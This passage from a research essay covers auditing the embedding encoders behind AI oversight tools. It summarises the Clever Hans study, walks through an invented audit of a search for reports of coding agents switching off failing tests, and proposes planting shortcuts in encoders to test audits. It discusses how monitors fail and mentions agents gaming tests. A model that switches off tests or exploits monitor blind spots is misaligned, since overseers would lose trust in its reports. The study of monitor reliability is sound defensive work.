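Users of these systems see clusters, not pair scores, but one can trace a cluster assignment back to pair scores. K-means assigns an embedding x to the centre c with the smallest squared distance:

‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 x · c + ‖c‖²

The first term is the same for every centre. The centre is the average of its members' embeddings m₁ to mₙ, so the second term contains the average similarity between x and those members:

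x · c = (1/n) Σᵢ x · mᵢ

Whether x joins cluster 1 or cluster 2 therefore depends on the difference between two average similarities and a constant for each cluster. As with two documents competing for a rank, one can compute an attribution matrix for x and each member in a sample from each cluster, sum each matrix's rows, and average these sums within each cluster. Subtracting cluster 2's averages from cluster 1's then shows which words in a summary put it in cluster 1, as long as one also reports the reference terms.

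### The Clever Hans study

The closest precedent for such an audit is *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, in which Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP to look for image encoders that judge images to be similar for the wrong reasons. The title refers to a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its handler's posture and expression (*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*).

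The study examined the encoders CLIP, PubMedCLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on medical scans. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained without captions to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same picture.

To test PubMedCLIP, the researchers simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans of infected patients existed. They combined a large set of older chest X-rays from one source, all without COVID-19, with a small mixed set from infected and uninfected patients. They then trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 percent. It classified every test image from the older set correctly, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 test images of uninfected patients from the mixed set. This 40 percent error rate is uncertain because the sample is small.

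When BiLRP explained why PubMedCLIP found two COVID-19 scans similar, the strongest links ran between written annotations on the images, not between signs of disease. The classifier could inherit this flaw because its score is itself a weighted sum of similarities to the training images xᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ (x · xᵢ) + θ

Here the x's are embeddings, and αᵢ and θ are learned constants. The older set supplied 94 percent of the uninfected training images, and its annotations looked different from those in the mixed set. An uninfected patient's scan from the mixed set was therefore not very similar to most uninfected examples. For the X-rays, the evidence for this account is the explanations and the difference between the two sets.

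The evidence for everyday photographs is stronger because the researchers also changed the images. For two pictures of garbage trucks, BiLRP showed that CLIP matched a printed logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks. The researchers then trained classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and inserted a logo into every test image. For pictures of fish, all three encoders matched the people holding the fish, so the researchers tested classifiers for 16 kinds of fish on only the images that included people, and rebalanced the classes. The table shows accuracy in percent. The supervised network was trained on labelled images.

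| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP after repair | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo barely affected the other networks, so CLIP's loss of 4.5 points did not come from the logo covering useful parts of the pictures. The fish result is harder to interpret because photographs with people may be more difficult, and the supervised network also lost 2 points on them.

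The researchers repaired CLIP by removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. This almost eliminated the effect of the logo without reducing accuracy on the original pictures. It would probably harm performance on tasks where reading text is useful, such as finding photographs of a street sign. Kauffmann and colleagues favour repairing the encoder over correcting each classifier built on it, because every later task then benefits.

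They also studied a system that detects faulty products by comparing their photographs, pixel by pixel, with photographs of faultless ones. LRP explanations showed that the system relied on very fine detail. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smoothed out this detail, the share of faults the system missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. Blurring the photographs beforehand restored most of the lost performance. An oversight system could fail in the same way after a seemingly harmless change to how it cleans up text.

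### An audit, step by step

In this invented example, a company stores short reports of what its coding agents do. A reviewer wants to find agents that switched off a failing test, so they take the report of one known incident and search for the 50 reports with the most similar embeddings. The known report has headings, bullet points and a block of code.

The auditor first samples pairs from real searches. The sample should include top results, reports ranked just below fiftieth, and some random reports, because the top results alone don't include what the search missed. People then label each report by whether an agent really switched off a test. One sampled report describes an update to a project's instructions and scores 0.81 with the known incident, which puts it in the top 50. Another describes an agent that did switch off a test, but it is written in plain prose, and its score of 0.74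 is too low for the top 50.

Next, the auditor computes an attribution matrix for each pair. The cells are easier to read when summed into groups, here with layout marks (such as bullets) separate from words. The auditor reports the reference terms alongside them:

| Part of the score | Irrelevant report, same layout | Relevant report, plain prose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout with layout | 0.33 | 0.02 | +0.31 |
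| Words with words | 0.12 | 0.38 | −0.26 |
| Layout with words | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Reference terms | 0.30 | 0.28 | +0.02 |
| Score | 0.81 | 0.74 | +0.07 |

The words favour the relevant report, but the layout outweighs them. The reference terms contribute little to the gap. If they had contributed most of it, the auditor would have needed to look for a property of the individual reports, such as length, instead of a match.

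One pair could be unrepresentative, so the auditor repeats the analysis for 300 comparisons between a relevant and an irrelevant report. The layout cells contribute most to the gap in 85 of the 120 comparisons that the model ranked wrongly, but in only 20 of the 180 it ranked correctly. Running the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the layout match exists before training.

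The auditor can now state the suspected shortcut precisely enough to be wrong: two reports with the same layout score higher than two reports with the same content in different layouts. Testing this on the same pairs would be circular, since they suggested it. The auditor therefore takes 100 fresh incidents and scores four versions of a second report against each one, keeping the wording as similar as possible. The average scores are:

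| | Same layout | Plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Different behaviour | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Matching the layout adds 0.16 or 0.22 to the score, while matching the behaviour adds 0.10 or 0.16. Reports with the wrong behaviour but the right layout score 0.80, above the 0.74 for reports that describe the right behaviour in prose, which confirms that the model uses layout as a shortcut. As a control, renaming the files in a report changes its score by only 0.02. The edits also correct the attributions. The layout cells for the irrelevant report in the earlier table add up to 0.33, but removing its layout lowers its score by 0.22.

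Finally, the auditor measures how the shortcut affects the reviewer's work. Suppose staff have found 40 incidents in the collection by other means, 20 in the known report's layout and 20 in prose. The top 50 results include 18 of the incidents in that layout and 5 of those in prose. After the company removes all layout marks and embeds the reports again, the top 50 include 17 and 15, which raises the total from 23 to 32. If the reviewer had always read the top 500 and all 40 incidents were among them, the shortcut would only have made the reviewer take longer to find them.

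### What the auditor needs access to

The sampling, edits and final measurement in this example need only the model's outputs, but the choice of attribution method depends on how much access the auditor has to the model.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Weights | compute integrated Jacobians or BiLRP, compare with random weights, repair the network |
| Embeddings of any text | edit and mask texts, measure reference terms, train a sparse autoencoder |
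| Scores of any pair | edit and mask texts, with a separate request for every pair |
| Finished clusters only | compare the names and sizes of clusters |

Anthropic could probably carry out the full audit on Clio. For its embeddings, the Clio paper cites all-mpnet-base-v2, an openly available sentence encoder from the same family as the one Möller and colleagues explained. The inputs are short summaries, so the computation needed to explain long texts would not be an obstacle. Hodoscope normally uses Gemini Embedding 001, and Zhong and colleagues also tried OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Both are commercial services that return embeddings without releasing the weights, so Hodoscope users would have to rely on masking and edits.

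An auditor who has only a model's embeddings can still do a good deal. For example, Park and colleagues trained feature dictionaries for a retriever using only its embeddings, and an auditor could use such a dictionary to look for features that represent layout or length.

Outside researchers in the Anthropic pilot had the least access, for privacy reasons. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on real Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. An audit of the encoder on public data could fail for the same reason. As a compromise, the auditor could write the tests, and the operator could run them on private conversations and release only the totals.

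### Are controlled edits enough?

In the invented example, all the evidence for the shortcut came from the edits. An experienced auditor might have suspected the layout from the start and skipped the attributions. Edits measure the effect of a change directly, while attributions can mispredict it and need more access and computation. Someone with a limited budget could reasonably spend all of it on edits.

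Edits test only the properties that someone has thought to change, and a text has countless properties. Eberle and colleagues give examples that few people would have put on a list. An image encoder gave high similarity to successive video frames of a golfer, partly because of a small red object in the grass. They also compared two scanned astronomical tables with identical content. A network they had built to match pairs of digits linked the right numbers, but the general-purpose encoder VGG-16 did not tell the numbers apart and partly matched the tables' borders. One pair of tables was enough to raise this suspicion, but measuring the effect would take edits on many tables.

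Similarly, in the X-ray study, BiLRP pointed to the annotations without information about which source each image came from. Comparing accuracy between the two sources also exposed a problem, but required that information.

Auditors could also have a language model suggest why an encoder scored certain pairs too high, then test those explanations by editing the pairs, much as RewardExplainer does for reward models. This doesn't require access to the encoder's weights. Attribution is therefore worth the extra effort only if it leads auditors to real shortcuts that methods that take less work miss, or leads them there sooner.

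### Testing the audit with planted flaws

A fair comparison of audit methods requires encoders with known flaws. If an audit of an ordinary encoder finds nothing, the encoder may be sound or the method may have missed its flaws. If researchers plant the flaws themselves, they can count how many an audit finds.

Researchers could make 40 copies of an encoder and fine-tune 20 of them to rely on a shortcut, such as a shared layout, a closing phrase or the name of the agent. The other 20 would receive the same amount of training without a shortcut. The researchers would use edits to confirm that each planted shortcut affects the scores. Results on ordinary benchmarks should barely change, or the flaw would be too easy to notice. Three teams would then audit the copies in a fixed time without knowing which are flawed. One would use attributions and edits, another only edits, and the third edits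 suggested by a language model.

The results would show how much an all-clear lowers the chance that an encoder has a serious shortcut. Suppose half of all encoders have one, and the audit wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. If the audit detects 90 percent of the shortcuts, an all-clear lowers the chance from 50 to 10 percent. If it detects only 40 percent, an all-clear lowers the chance only to 40 percent.

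Some existing experiments come close to this design. Eberle and colleagues trained a small network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits. It learned the task almost perfectly, so the correct explanation was known, and BiLRP came closer to it than three simpler methods. Vasileiou and Eberle did much the same with a text encoder that counted shared nouns. But in both cases the network worked as intended and the researchers already knew what to look for, so the experiments tested the explanations rather than an auditor's ability to notice a flaw. Kauffmann and colleagues planted the misleading feature in the data by inserting logos into pictures, but did not change the encoder.

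Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Fine-tuning on a single shortcut could produce one strong effect, while a natural encoder may rely a little on many things. Researchers could plant several weak shortcuts in the same copy and reduce their strength until auditors no longer find them. The method is sensitive enough if auditors can still find the smallest effect that changes what a reviewer sees.
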